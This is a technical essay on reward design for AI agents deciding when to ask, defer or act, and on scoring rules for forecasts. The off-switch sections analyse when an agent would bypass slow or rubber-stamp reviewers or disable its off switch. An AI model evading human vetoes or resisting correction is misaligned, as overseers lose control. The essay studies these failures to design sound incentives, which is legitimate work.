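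A trained agent might not follow this calculation, since changing the abstention reward alone has had uneven effects. A designer who applies the confidence threshold after training can keep the standard for answering fixed while changing the bonus for acting early, and measure how much less evidence the agent gathers.

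## Setting the reward for asking or deferring to a person

An unsure agent can ask a person a question and then decide for itself, or it can defer, which leaves the decision to the person. Either way, the person's answer is evidence that takes up their time, arrives after a delay and may be wrong, so the calculations for tests and searches still apply. The main difference is that a person may know things that no test or document can reveal, such as what they want.

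### What a veto is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is considering an action but doesn't know how much it would benefit a person. The benefit, U, is negative if the action does harm. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and let the person allow or veto it. The person knows U but cannot fully explain it to the robot.

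A well-informed, rational person allows the action when U is positive and vetoes it when U is negative. Deferring is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], where E means the average over the robot's beliefs about U. Without the person, the robot expects E[U] if it acts and 0 if it switches itself off. Neither is more than E[max(U, 0)], for the same reason that free evidence cannot hurt an ideal reasoner. If the robot thinks the action could either help or harm, deferring is strictly better.

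Suppose the action is worth 1 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2. Acting alone is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Deferring is worth 0.8, because the veto removes the expected loss of 0.4.

The original game has no delay, but one is easy to add. If waiting for the person's reply multiplies the reward by γ, deferring is worth 0.8γ, so the agent should defer only if γ is above 0.5. In general, when acting alone has a positive expected value, the threshold is E[U]/E[max(U, 0)]. If the possible harm were −4 instead of −2, acting alone would be worth 0, and the agent should defer at any positive γ.

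This γ covers the whole wait for a reply, and people are slow compared with software. A discount factor of 0.99 per step compounds to less than 0.5 after 69 steps. If each step takes a second, the agent gets more reward by bypassing anyone who takes longer than about a minute to reply. When the delay does little harm, a designer can stop the discounting while the agent waits and subtract a fixed penalty for interrupting the person. In the example, the agent should then defer if the penalty is below 0.4.

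### When the person makes mistakes

Some people should not have a veto. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the calculation to any pattern of human error. Deferring is worth the expected gain from good actions that the person allows, minus the expected loss from harmful actions that the person fails to stop. (The printed theorem has a slip in the second term, but the proof has the correct version.)

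If the person errs with probability e, both when the action is good and when it is harmful, deferring in the example is worth γ(0.8(1 − e) − 0.4e) = γ(0.8 − 1.2e).

| Person's error rate | Value of deferring with no delay | Defer if γ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| One third or more | 0.40 or less | never worthwhile |

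The type of error reviewers make also matters. Deferring to a reviewer who approves everything is worth 0.4γ, which is less than acting alone. An agent trained with such reviewers would learn to skip the review, which is optimal under its reward. Before increasing the reward for deferring, a designer should check that the reviewers stop harmful actions.

People may also be more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by setting the probability that the person allows the action to 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β makes the person's choices more random. With β = 1, the person in the example allows the good action 73% of the time and the harmful one 12% of the time. Deferring is then worth 0.54 with no delay, and the threshold for γ is about 0.74.

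An overconfident agent will defer too rarely even if the person is reliable. Suppose the agent puts the chance of harm at 5% when it is really 20%. It values acting alone at 0.85 and deferring at 0.95γ, so it defers only if γ is above 0.89. At γ = 0.8, it acts alone and earns 0.4 on average, when deferring would have earned 0.64. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so making it doubt itself more than the evidence warrants isn't a good remedy. But it does need some uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is fallible, a robot with no uncertainty will disable its off switch.

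The original result also assumes a single decision in which the person is the agent's only source of information about U. If the agent could learn U another way, it might do better to disable the switch, learn U and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this among the result's weaknesses, along with Carey's finding that an agent with wrong initial beliefs about a person's values or rationality can still resist correction.

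### Deciding when to ask the user

If the agent asks a question but still makes the decision itself, the person's answer works like a test result. *CAPTURE* (2026) gives a rule for questions with two possible answers, where the person is equally reliable whichever answer is correct and the agent follows the person's answer. The agent should ask if its chance of error without asking is greater than the penalty for asking plus the person's error rate. In the comma example, the agent is wrong 30% of the time without help. If the user is wrong 10% of the time, asking is worthwhile when the penalty is below 0.20, the same limit as for the test with 90% accuracy.

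Most requests have more than two possible meanings. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model estimates the probability of each thing the user might want. The model then proposes several questions, each with a fixed set of answers. For each question, it predicts the user's answer under each possibility and calculates the value of information from those predictions. The agent asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds the penalty for asking it, and otherwise acts.

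The researchers tested the value-of-information method on four tasks with simulated users: guessing one of 100 animals for a reward of 1, diagnosing one of 15 conditions for a reward of 10, choosing a flight for someone with known past choices, and shopping from requests with details such as size or color removed. They compared it with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when unsure, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. They tuned the number of questions and the threshold for each penalty for asking, while the value-of-information method needed no tuning.

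A single confidence threshold works badly when the stakes vary, as one comparison shows. Each question carried a penalty of 0.05. In an animal game, the agent had the right answer after eight questions, with 55% confidence. It stopped there under the value-of-information method, while a 90% threshold required nine more questions. In a diagnosis, the agent stopped after nine questions with the wrong answer under the 90% threshold. Another question was then worth an estimated 0.70, so under the value-of-information method the agent continued to the 13th question and changed its diagnosis.

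The table gives total scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a mix of animal games and diagnoses.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best tuned alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | −0.96 |

The method did best when the penalty for asking was moderate. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01, it scored 14.14, slightly below the 14.40 from always asking as many questions as the rules allowed. At the highest penalty in the table, it did worse than asking nothing. An agent that valued its questions correctly would not lose on average by asking them, so the model must have overestimated their value. The researchers also found that the models' probabilities were less accurate for diagnoses than for animals, and errors in diagnosis matter more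 because the reward is ten times as large.

An agent may not need to ask if the user can easily correct its work. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes this option in its calculation. Suppose an agent is 70% sure what a user means, a wrong draft does no harm, and either a question or a correction would settle the matter. Asking first always takes effort from the user, while acting first does so only in the 30% of cases that need a correction. Acting first is therefore better unless a correction takes more than 3.3 times as much effort as an answer. A draft that the user can correct isn't a commitment, so a reward that penalizes every early draft would discourage a useful way of gathering evidence.

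When users could correct its answers, their method needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the alternatives in the same test. On household tasks without corrections, it satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. These users were also simulated. Both this method and the one from Dong and colleagues look only one question ahead, so they can miss two questions that are worth asking only together.

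More reasoning doesn't replace this calculation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked for very few clarifications at higher reasoning settings. A model can also be trained to adjust how readily it asks based on a cost setting, as Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) did in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*.

### Training an agent to ask

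A reward can also teach an agent directly when to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) uses questions already labelled as ambiguous or clear. The agent earns 0.30 for asking about an ambiguous question, and loses 0.30 for failing to ask about an ambiguous question or for asking about a clear one. It earns nothing extra for correctly answering a clear question without asking.

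If a question is ambiguous with probability p, this bonus makes asking worth 0.6p − 0.3 and not asking worth −0.3p, so the agent should ask when p is above one third. If the agent also earned 0.30 for correctly not asking, the threshold would be one half. The full reward also includes the quality of the final answer and a further bonus for questions whose replies make the right answer more likely, so the actual threshold varies.

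On financial questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way asked for clarification on about 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. Before RL, it never asked in tests. Only 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so about six in ten of its requests for clarification would have been needless. A designer who values users' time more could increase the penalty for needless questions. The reward also has no per-question penalty, so on an ambiguous request the agent loses nothing by asking three questions when one would do.

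*Asking What Matters* trains a model to ask questions about software tasks, and rewards it for asking about facts that affect success and that the user can realistically provide. An important fact isn't worth asking for if the user doesn't know it.

### Asking early and acting early

An answer from a person can lose value while the agent works without it, because the agent may have to redo that work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this by removing a fact from 84 task descriptions and supplying it at a fixed point in the agent's work. The missing fact could be the goal, an input such as the location of the data, a constraint, or background context. The agents could not ask for it.

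One paper proposes that the value of an answer at time t is at most its value at the start multiplied by 1 − C(t), where C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing fact. If an answer would have raised the chance of success by 40 percentage points at the start, and a quarter of the actions so far depended on the missing fact, the answer can now add at most 30 points. The formula assumes that the agent cannot undo those actions. The paper's experiment did not measure C(t), so it tests only the general pattern.

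The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of code repairs. The percentages in the headings are shares of the number of actions a fully informed agent usually needs.

| Missing fact | Known at start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
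| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

The clearest result is that, in the short tool tasks, an answer about the user's goal lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through. In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet, but the agents produced another format by default. Learning the right format at the 10% point solved the problem. When they learned it halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and by 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format.

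Gulati and colleagues conclude that questions about inputs can wait until about halfway through a task, because agents can often find the data by exploring. The MCP-Atlas results give this little support, since an answer at 30% or 50% raised success only three points above never answering. The code repair results support it better. There, answers about inputs, goals and constraints all still helped at 90%, probably because an agent can rewrite code. These late gains contradict the paper's general claim that answers after the midpoint are worse than none. Each row of results covers only 18 to 31 combinations of model and task, so small differences mean little. On a third benchmark, of office tasks, even fully informed agents rarely succeeded, which hid any effect of timing.

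Agents also waste more work when answers come late. On the office tasks, the share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from 0% when the answer came 10% of the way through to 21.7% when it came 90% of the way through. Some of those actions may still have taught the agent something, so these figures are upper limits on the wasted work.

Asking early is different from acting early, and a reward for finishing quickly can encourage asking early. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, a question takes two, and an agent that doesn't ask has a 40% chance of pursuing the wrong goal. If it asks halfway through and has the wrong goal, it must redo ten steps. A correct result earns 1, discounted by a factor of 0.98 per step.

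| When the agent asks | Steps to finish | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 22 | 0.64 |
| Halfway | 22 or 32 | 0.59 |
| Never | 20 | 0.40 |

Asking at the start beats never asking unless γ is below 0.775 per step. But if the designer rewards the agent for a quick first action, or penalizes each question too heavily, the agent may skip the question and finish later than if it had asked. An evaluator should therefore measure the time until the agent commits to a correct result. Some questions are still not worth asking, because a user gains nothing from answering a question that the agent could settle by opening a file.

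Models left to choose their own timing often asked late or not at all. Gulati and colleagues gave three models from late 2025 office tasks, a tool for asking questions, and a warning that important facts might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but succeeded in only 3% of sessions, compared with Claude's 11%, although the models also differ in other ways.

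### When hesitation is the fault

Designers sometimes want an agent to step in sooner. In *ProActor*, Ding, He and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant that follows a conversation between a professional and a client and proposes software actions without waiting for an instruction. After each turn, the assistant lists possible actions and marks those that are ready to carry out. A language model that had seen the whole conversation supplied the reference actions and the turns at which they were ready.

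Their main reward is

(1 − λ) × match with the reference actions + λ × a judge's score.

The judge is a language model instructed to favor well-timed initiative. The weight λ rises during training from 0 to a chosen maximum, which *ProActor* calls a "speed-control knob". On conversations about home loans, raising the maximum made the measures of eagerness grow faster and the match with the reference actions improve more slowly. The table compares rewards on the same conversations.

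| Agent | Match with reference | Timing score | Actions marked ready | False triggers among ready actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on match only | 0.389 | 0.009 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Trained on both, λ up to 0.3 | 0.395 | 0.050 | 15.6% | 1.3% |
| Trained on judge's score only | 0.206 | 0.085 | 46.5% | 3.6% |
| Untrained Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 0.345 | 0.076 | 24.1% | 0.01% |

The agent trained only to match the reference almost never considered an action ready, so it was too hesitant. Adding some weight on timing corrected much of this without reducing its match with the reference. Training on the judge's score alone made the agent far more eager to act but halved the match. The untrained Gemini model had a better timing score than the agent trained on both rewards, and almost no false triggers, so a more capable model may fix hesitation better than a stronger reward for speed.

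The timing score itself favors haste because it counts an action as timely if the agent proposes it no later than the last turn at which the reference marks it ready, so no correct action can be too early. In customer-support conversations, training with λ up to 0.3 raised the share of actions marked ready from about 33% to 52%, while the share of false triggers among them rose from about 4% to 11%. By these averages, nearly a quarter of the additional ready actions were false triggers. The additional actions therefore do more good than harm only if a false trigger does less than about 3.3 times as much harm as a justified one does good.

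Caution also had some value in these conversations. In *ProActor*, when an untrained 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reasoned before deciding, the share of actions it marked ready fell from 51.5% to 27.9%. *ProActor* describes this effect as hesitation, but the share of false triggers also fell, from 7.7% to 3.1%.

The experiments scored proposals without carrying them out. The researchers recommend that a person approve any irreversible action, which gives that person the same veto as in the off-switch game. An assistant can then be quick to suggest an action and still let a person decide whether to carry it out. If an unwanted suggestion does a tenth as much harm as a useful one does good, the assistant should make the suggestion at any confidence above 9%. If it acts alone and a mistake does twice as much harm as a success does good, it needs a confidence of at least 67%.

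## Scoring forecasts that can be revised

A forecaster who states a probability leaves the decision open, as does an assistant that only suggests an action. Someone who on Monday gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning can raise it to 90% on Friday, after a new poll. Unlike the agent in the comma example, a forecaster who can revise can answer early and still use later evidence, so a designer can ask for early forecasts without encouraging guesses. This works only if the score handles time sensibly and the forecaster does revise.

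### Four ways to average the error

Most forecasting tournaments use some form of the Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and what happened. Lower scores are better. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues add up the squared gaps for every possible answer in *Individual foresight* (2025). On a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 60% then scores 0.32 if the event happens and 0.72 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.5, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2.

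The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 60% likely expects a score of 0.48 if they report 60% and a worse score, 0.66, if they report 90%.

In a tournament, a forecast stands until the forecaster changes it, so each day has its own error. The plain Brier score averages the errors over the days on which the forecaster had a forecast standing, and ignores the rest. The mean-daily score fills each silent day with the average error of everyone who did have a forecast. The ignorance-prior score instead charges 0.5 for a silent day, as if the forecaster had said 50%. The time-weighted score, which Schuler and colleagues propose, also charges 0.5 for silence but gives later days more weight:

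time-weighted score = sum of (weight × error) over all days ÷ sum of the weights.

In the linear version, the weight of day t is simply t.

Suppose a question stays open for ten days and the event then happens. Forecaster A says 60% for the first five days and 90% after that. B makes no forecast for the first five days and then says 90%. C says 90% for the first five days and 60% after that.

| Score | A | B | C |
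|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Brier | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Ignorance-prior | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Linear time-weighted | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

B wins easily under the plain score, although A gave the same forecast in the second half and a useful one in the first, when B gave none. B's mean-daily score depends on how the other forecasters did while B was silent. If their average error in the first half was below A's 0.32, B still beats A.

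The plain score also lets forecasters skip hard questions. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), Sempere and Lawsen prove that someone whose average score equals the expected score of an honest 10% forecast should avoid every question with a true probability between 10% and 90%. Forecasters can also skip the hard days of a single question by starting late.

The time-weighted score penalizes forecasters for periods without a forecast, but it doesn't give extra credit for being right early. C was right early and less sure later, and ranks behind B, who made no forecast for half the time the question was open. Schuler and colleagues defend this ranking by arguing that evidence accumulates, so a late error is less excusable, and an early success followed by a late error was probably luck. The first five days carry only 27% of the total weight, compared with half under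 the ignorance-prior score. If making a forecast takes effort, the linear weights therefore give a forecaster less reason to start early than equal weights would. Weights that grow exponentially nearly remove that reason, with A scoring 0.022 and B 0.023.

These weights suit someone who wants to identify skilled forecasters. An organization that must act on day three benefits more from a good forecast on day two than from one on day nine, so it should give day two more weight. Schuler and colleagues reply that lucky early forecasts will not keep guiding decisions well. That is true over many questions, but averaging a proper score over those questions already separates luck from skill without extra weight on the last days.

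The penalty for silence matters as much as the weights. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, compared each day's error with the median forecaster's and counted silent days as zero. *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) points out that forecasters who start early can gain or lose more under this rule. In its example, someone who wrongly leans towards "no" for two days ranks below someone who makes the same mistake only on the second day. The paper proposes a penalty of 2, the largest possible error, for each silent day. But then even complete confidence in a wrong answer scores no worse than silence. The later penalty of 0.5 is better because an honest forecast never has a worse expected score than that.

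### What the scores show in a real tournament

Schuler and colleagues first compared the scores in a simulation, where they knew each forecaster's true skill. In each run, 200 simulated forecasters answered ten questions that stayed open for 90 days. Every score that took timing into account tracked skill better on average than the plain Brier score, and the linear, square-root and logistic weights gave the most consistent results. However, the simulation assumed that skilled forecasters start earlier and update more often. When the researchers removed those links, the time-weighted scores lost their advantage.

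They then applied the scores to the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 with funding from a US intelligence research agency. The data included 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria until a certain date. The plain score was only moderately related to the others, with regression weights of 0.63 to 0.69. The other scores were almost interchangeable, with weights of 0.94 to 1.00. The weight between the ignorance-prior and linear time-weighted scores was 0.99, so most of the difference from the plain score comes from how a rule scores periods without a forecast, and very little comes from the extra weight on late errors.

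Counting the days without a forecast changed one well-known conclusion. Earlier research had found that a short online course in probability and working in teams each made people better forecasters. Both showed a small benefit under the plain score, but neither had a detectable effect under the scores that count days without a forecast. Schuler and colleagues suggest that courses and team meetings take time, which delays people's forecasts. They didn't test this explanation, and they used very strict confidence intervals (99.92%), so they could have missed a small benefit. Still, a designer who trains forecasters, human or artificial, should check whether training that improves individual forecasts also delays them.

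Teams of "superforecasters", the top 2% from earlier rounds, did better than other forecasters under every score. Their advantage was largest under the linear time-weighted score, where the regression weight was −0.85, compared with about −0.56 under the plain score. Schuler and colleagues take this as a reason to make the linear version the default. The argument is not very strong, because past performance determined who joined these teams, and people who forecast early and often would gain from any score that penalizes people for not having a forecast.

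### How Metaculus rewards early and continuous forecasting

Metaculus, a large public forecasting platform, averages each forecaster's score over the lifetime of the question, according to its *Scores FAQ*. Metaculus explains that scoring a single forecast works well when everyone forecasts at the same time, but that averaging encourages people to update, which matters to readers who want current forecasts. It uses a logarithmic score, based on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Like the Brier score, it is proper, but it reacts more strongly to forecasts near 0 or 100%. The "Baseline" version compares a forecast with equal odds on every answer, and the "Peer" version compares it with everyone else's forecasts on the same question.

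In 2024 Metaculus changed how tournaments turn these scores into prizes, as Sylvain describes in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*. Under the new rule, a forecaster's total is the sum of their Peer scores, with zero for any question they skipped, and their share of the prize money is proportional to the square of that total. In one example with a $1,000 prize, a forecaster who averages +40 on all 30 questions wins $762, while an equally good forecaster who joins halfway through wins $190. Joining halfway now earns about 25% of the prize for full participation, down from about 39% under the old rule.

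This rewards participation heavily, but it doesn't reward forecasts just for being early. Someone whose early forecasts are worse than the crowd's gets negative Peer scores and would score higher without those forecasts.

Squaring the total can reward forecasters for taking risks. A forecaster heading for a total of 1,000 could take a gamble that ends at 500 or 1,500 with equal probability. The average total stays the same, but the average of its square rises by 25%, so the expected prize can rise too. Honest forecasts therefore maximize the expected total but not necessarily the expected winnings. Sempere and Lawsen had similarly criticized the earlier tournaments because prizes for the top few places encouraged forecasters to distort their probabilities to win one.

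Some contests on the same platform make the early forecast final. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* based its rankings and $10,000 prize pool on a snapshot of all forecasts taken on January 17. Participants could keep updating all year, but those updates counted only toward the site's own leaderboards. Participants who expected useful news in February could not use it to improve their contest forecasts.

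### When traders hold information back

A forecaster who speaks early can still use later evidence but also reveals evidence to rivals. This disclosure matters most in prediction markets, where everyone sees the current estimate. In a design by Robin Hanson, each trader replaces the current estimate with a new one. Once the outcome is known, the trader receives the score of the new estimate minus the score of the one it replaced.

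*Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) gives an example in which an expert should stay silent. The market is estimating a number. Each signal about it is too high or too low by the same unknown amount, with equal probability, so anyone who sees one signal of each kind can average them and get the exact number. The expert gets a signal on Sunday, the public gets one on Monday, and the expert gets another on Tuesday. If the expert reveals Sunday's signal, the public has a 50% chance of working out the number on Monday, and the expert has only a 25% chance of being the one to announce it on Tuesday. Staying silent raises the expert's chance to 75%.

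Other researchers have worked out when traders reveal information promptly. Two signals are substitutes if each is worth less once the other is known, as is roughly true of two polls of the same voters. Traders with such signals do best to reveal them honestly and as early as possible. Signals are complements if each is worth more with the other, like two halves of a password, and traders then reveal theirs as late as possible. In mixed cases, a trader may gain by misleading the market first and correcting it later.

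A proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only when a trader ignores how their report affects later trades. Ban studied a case in which one trader moves, a rival responds, and the first trader moves again, and the traders' signals have normally distributed errors. Under the logarithmic score, the first trader is honest on the first move unless the errors are too strongly correlated. Under the Brier score, honesty on the first move is never the best strategy.

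Ban's remedy is to discount each estimate's score according to when the trader made it. If S is the score and k(t) is a weight that falls over time, a trader who replaces an estimate made at time t′ receives

k(t) × S(new estimate) − k(t′) × S(old estimate).

The first trader does best by leaving as little profit as possible for the rival, who earns money by improving on the first trader's estimate. The discount gives that estimate more weight in the rival's payment, so a poor estimate costs the first trader more. In the settings Ban studied, a steep enough discount restores prompt, honest reporting unless the traders' signals are perfectly correlated.

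The underlying score must never be positive, or the expected payment for an honest forecast can become negative. Suppose the score is minus the Brier score. The market stands at 50%, with a weight of 1, and a trader who believes 60% arrives when the weight has fallen to 0.8. The expected payment for an honest forecast is 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.48 = 0.116. If the designer adds 1 to every score, the expected payment becomes 0.8 × 0.52 − 0.5 = −0.084, so the trader does not report the forecast. Adding a constant does not affect payments in an undiscounted market, but here it deters all small late improvements.

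Negative scores also have a drawback. A trader with no information who repeats the 50% estimate still receives 0.10. Ban accepts this because the market's total loss stays bounded, and because deducting the unearned part would bring back the incentive to mislead. The rule can also reward delay. In the example, a trader who can act only once and has no rivals expects 0.02 for trading immediately and 0.116 for waiting until the weight falls to 0.8. This stalling problem arises whenever a schedule discounts penalties. A trader who can act again avoids it by repeating the forecast later, provided that nobody else trades first.

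Forecasters can also withhold their reasons while publishing their probabilities. Sempere and Lawsen found that eight of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they forecast. One top-ten forecaster reported commenting less over time after realizing that it was better not to share.

### Early payment and inflated probabilities

A proper score can still encourage exaggeration if the forecaster receives the reward sooner for one outcome than for another. Many forecasting questions are about whether an event will happen before a deadline. If it happens early, the organizers score the forecast early, but if it doesn't happen, they score it at the deadline. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, prove that forecasters who prefer earlier rewards should then overstate the probability of the event.

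They illustrate this with a best-of-three match in which one player leads by one game to none. The leader can win the series in game two or game three, while the opponent can win only in game three. Let P be the probability that the leader wins the series and P₂ the probability that this happens in game two. The forecaster values a payment after game two 1 + r times as much as the same payment after game three. With the squared error as the penalty, the expected penalty for stating a probability G is

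(1 − P)G² + (P + rP₂)(1 − G)².

The first term covers an upset, and the second covers a win for the leader, with extra weight for an early one. Setting the slope to zero gives the best forecast:

G = (P + rP₂)/(1 + rP₂).

If each game is a coin toss, P is 0.75 and P₂ is 0.5. A forecaster with r = 0.1 should say 76.2%, and one with r = 0.5 should say 80%. The forecast equals the honest probability, P, only if r is zero or an early win is impossible. If asked for the opponent's chance of winning, the same forecasters should say 23.8% and 20% instead of 25%.

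The same distortion affects forecasts of when an event will happen. Suppose an event is equally likely to happen at any moment in the next year, and the forecaster values a payment a year away at 37% of an immediate one. Under a common scoring rule, the forecaster does best to report a 62% chance that the event happens by midyear, although the true chance is 50%. As the forecaster's impatience grows without limit, the best forecast moves all the probability to the earliest possible date.

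To find out whether people do this, Hoga and Lehmann collected the 2,005 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus that had been settled by August 2024. They classified 775 as having a fixed date, such as whether Republicans would control the US Senate after the 2022 election. Another 798 could be settled early only if the answer was yes, such as whether Emmanuel Macron would dissolve the French National Assembly before the end of his term. The platform awards points soon after each outcome, so forecasters on these questions get their points earlier if the event happens than if it doesn't.

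They compared each forecaster's results on the two kinds of question, for the 202 people who had made at least 80 forecasts of each kind. They also reweighted the forecasts so that topics such as elections and technology had similar influence in both groups. This table gives the average forecast implied by their fitted lines.

| How often the events happened | Forecast, fixed date | Forecast, could happen early |
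|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.1% | 15.1% |
| 30% | 32.9% | 36.4% |
| 50% | 51.6% | 57.7% |
| 70% | 70.4% | 79.1% |

Forecasts for fixed dates were close to the true frequencies, while those for events that could happen early were too high, especially for likely events. The fitted straight line is only an approximation, since at a frequency of 90% it implies an impossible forecast of 100.4%. But the raw data show the same pattern: when the forecast was 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time for fixed dates and 17.1% of the time when it could happen early. Hoga and Lehmann estimate that removing the extra bias would have improved accuracy by more than 3.5%.

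The comparison shows a bias but not its cause. People might overestimate how soon things change, however their forecasts are rewarded. Hoga and Lehmann argue against this explanation using a limited set of questions that asked whether something would not happen. Forecasts on those questions were too low, as their theory predicts, and they think a cognitive bias would be unlikely to reverse with the wording. This rules out a general habit of stating high numbers, but not a habit of expecting too much change, because someone who overestimates the chance that a parliament will be dissolved will also underestimate the chance that it will survive.

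The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. In their formula, extra weight on early outcomes multiplies the forecast odds of the event, as it does under Metaculus's logarithmic score. Moving a forecast from 70% to 79% requires weighting the score about 60% more when the event happens than when it doesn't. Half of the forecasts looked no more than 118 days ahead, so a weighting that large would imply extraordinary impatience for reputation points. Hoga and Lehmann, by contrast, suspect that people's preference for honesty kept the distortion smaller than full self-interest would have made it. An experiment that varied only the payment date could settle the question.

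The mathematics applies to a trained model whatever explains people's behaviour. Suppose a designer trains a forecasting model with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per day and scores each forecast when the question resolves. The event has a 30% chance of happening on day 10, and otherwise the question closes on day 100. A score keeps 90% of its value on day 10 and 37% on day 100, so the model maximizes its expected reward by forecasting 51%. This happens even though the score itself is proper and the designer did not intend to reward overestimates.

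Averaging can cause the same problem without any discounting. Sempere and Lawsen prove that the score on Good Judgment Open is not proper, and that a forecaster can sometimes gain by stating a much higher probability than they believe. This can happen, for example, when a site divides the total error by the number of days a question was open. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an event happens after two days and closes the question. Otherwise the question stays open for ten days, and everyone is certain of the answer from day three. The first two days make up the whole average if the event happens, and a fifth of it if it doesn't. The forecast with the best expected score for those days is therefore 68%, or 89% if the weight on each day rises linearly with time. Dividing by the planned number of days removes this distortion.

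Hoga and Lehmann consider four remedies for early payment:

- The organizers can increase later payments to offset the discounting, but they would need to know each forecaster's discount rate. This is feasible for a model, because the designer chose γ.
- They can ask whether the event will have happened by a fixed date, and pay nobody until then. Hoga and Lehmann prefer this option for its simplicity, although long-term questions would still pay very late.
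- They can stop rewarding forecasts, which also removes the reason to make good ones.
- They can correct the forecasts afterwards, if they know how much people exaggerate.

### Models that forecast once and stop

A score that rewards early forecasts and revisions helps only if the agent revises. Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FutureSim* by replaying the news from late December 2025 to March 2026, one day at a time, to language models whose training data ended earlier. The models could search past articles, submit or change forecasts on 330 questions, and move to the next day. One question was who would become Nepal's prime minister. The models had to suggest the possible answers themselves and give each a probability.

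A forecast's daily score is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors. Complete confidence in the right answer scores 1, no forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in a wrong answer scores −1. The time-weighted score averages each question's daily scores over the days it is open, then adds up the averages and multiplies by 100. Despite the name, it gives every day of a question equal weight, unlike the rule from Schuler and colleagues.

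This score gives an honest agent a good reason to answer early and an even better reason to revise. Suppose a question is open for 40 days. The agent's best answer has a 40% chance of being right for the first 20 days and a 90% chance from day 21.

| Strategy | Expected average score |
|---|---|
| Forecast at once and revise on day 21 | 0.485 |
| Wait until day 21 to forecast | 0.405 |
| Forecast at once and never revise | 0.160 |

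Failing to revise lowers the score by 0.325, compared with 0.08 for starting late. Overconfidence can make an early forecast worse than no forecast. An agent that gives its first answer a probability of 90%, when the answer has a 40% chance of being right, has an expected score of −0.09 for each day it leaves the forecast in place.

In the first runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models followed the worst strategy in the table. They submitted forecasts on the first day and then left them unchanged from day to day, until the researchers added instructions encouraging them to update. The reward can't explain this, because revising would have earned more, and the researchers had told the models in the prompt that the score rewarded updating. The researchers also hadn't trained the models on this reward. The behaviour resembles the third cause of premature action, a poor policy under a reward that favours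 a better one.

The best model, GPT 5.5, revised its forecasts day by day and finished with the right top answer on 24.8% of the questions. Its forecasts improved as news arrived, and it did use the news, since its accuracy was only 17.9% when the researchers stopped adding new articles. But its accuracy was higher, at 31.2%, when they asked it each question separately, one day before the answer became known. Part of this gap may come from attention, since the model then had only one question to handle at a time. Although accuracy improved, the Brier-based score barely changed, because the model spread its probabilities poorly.

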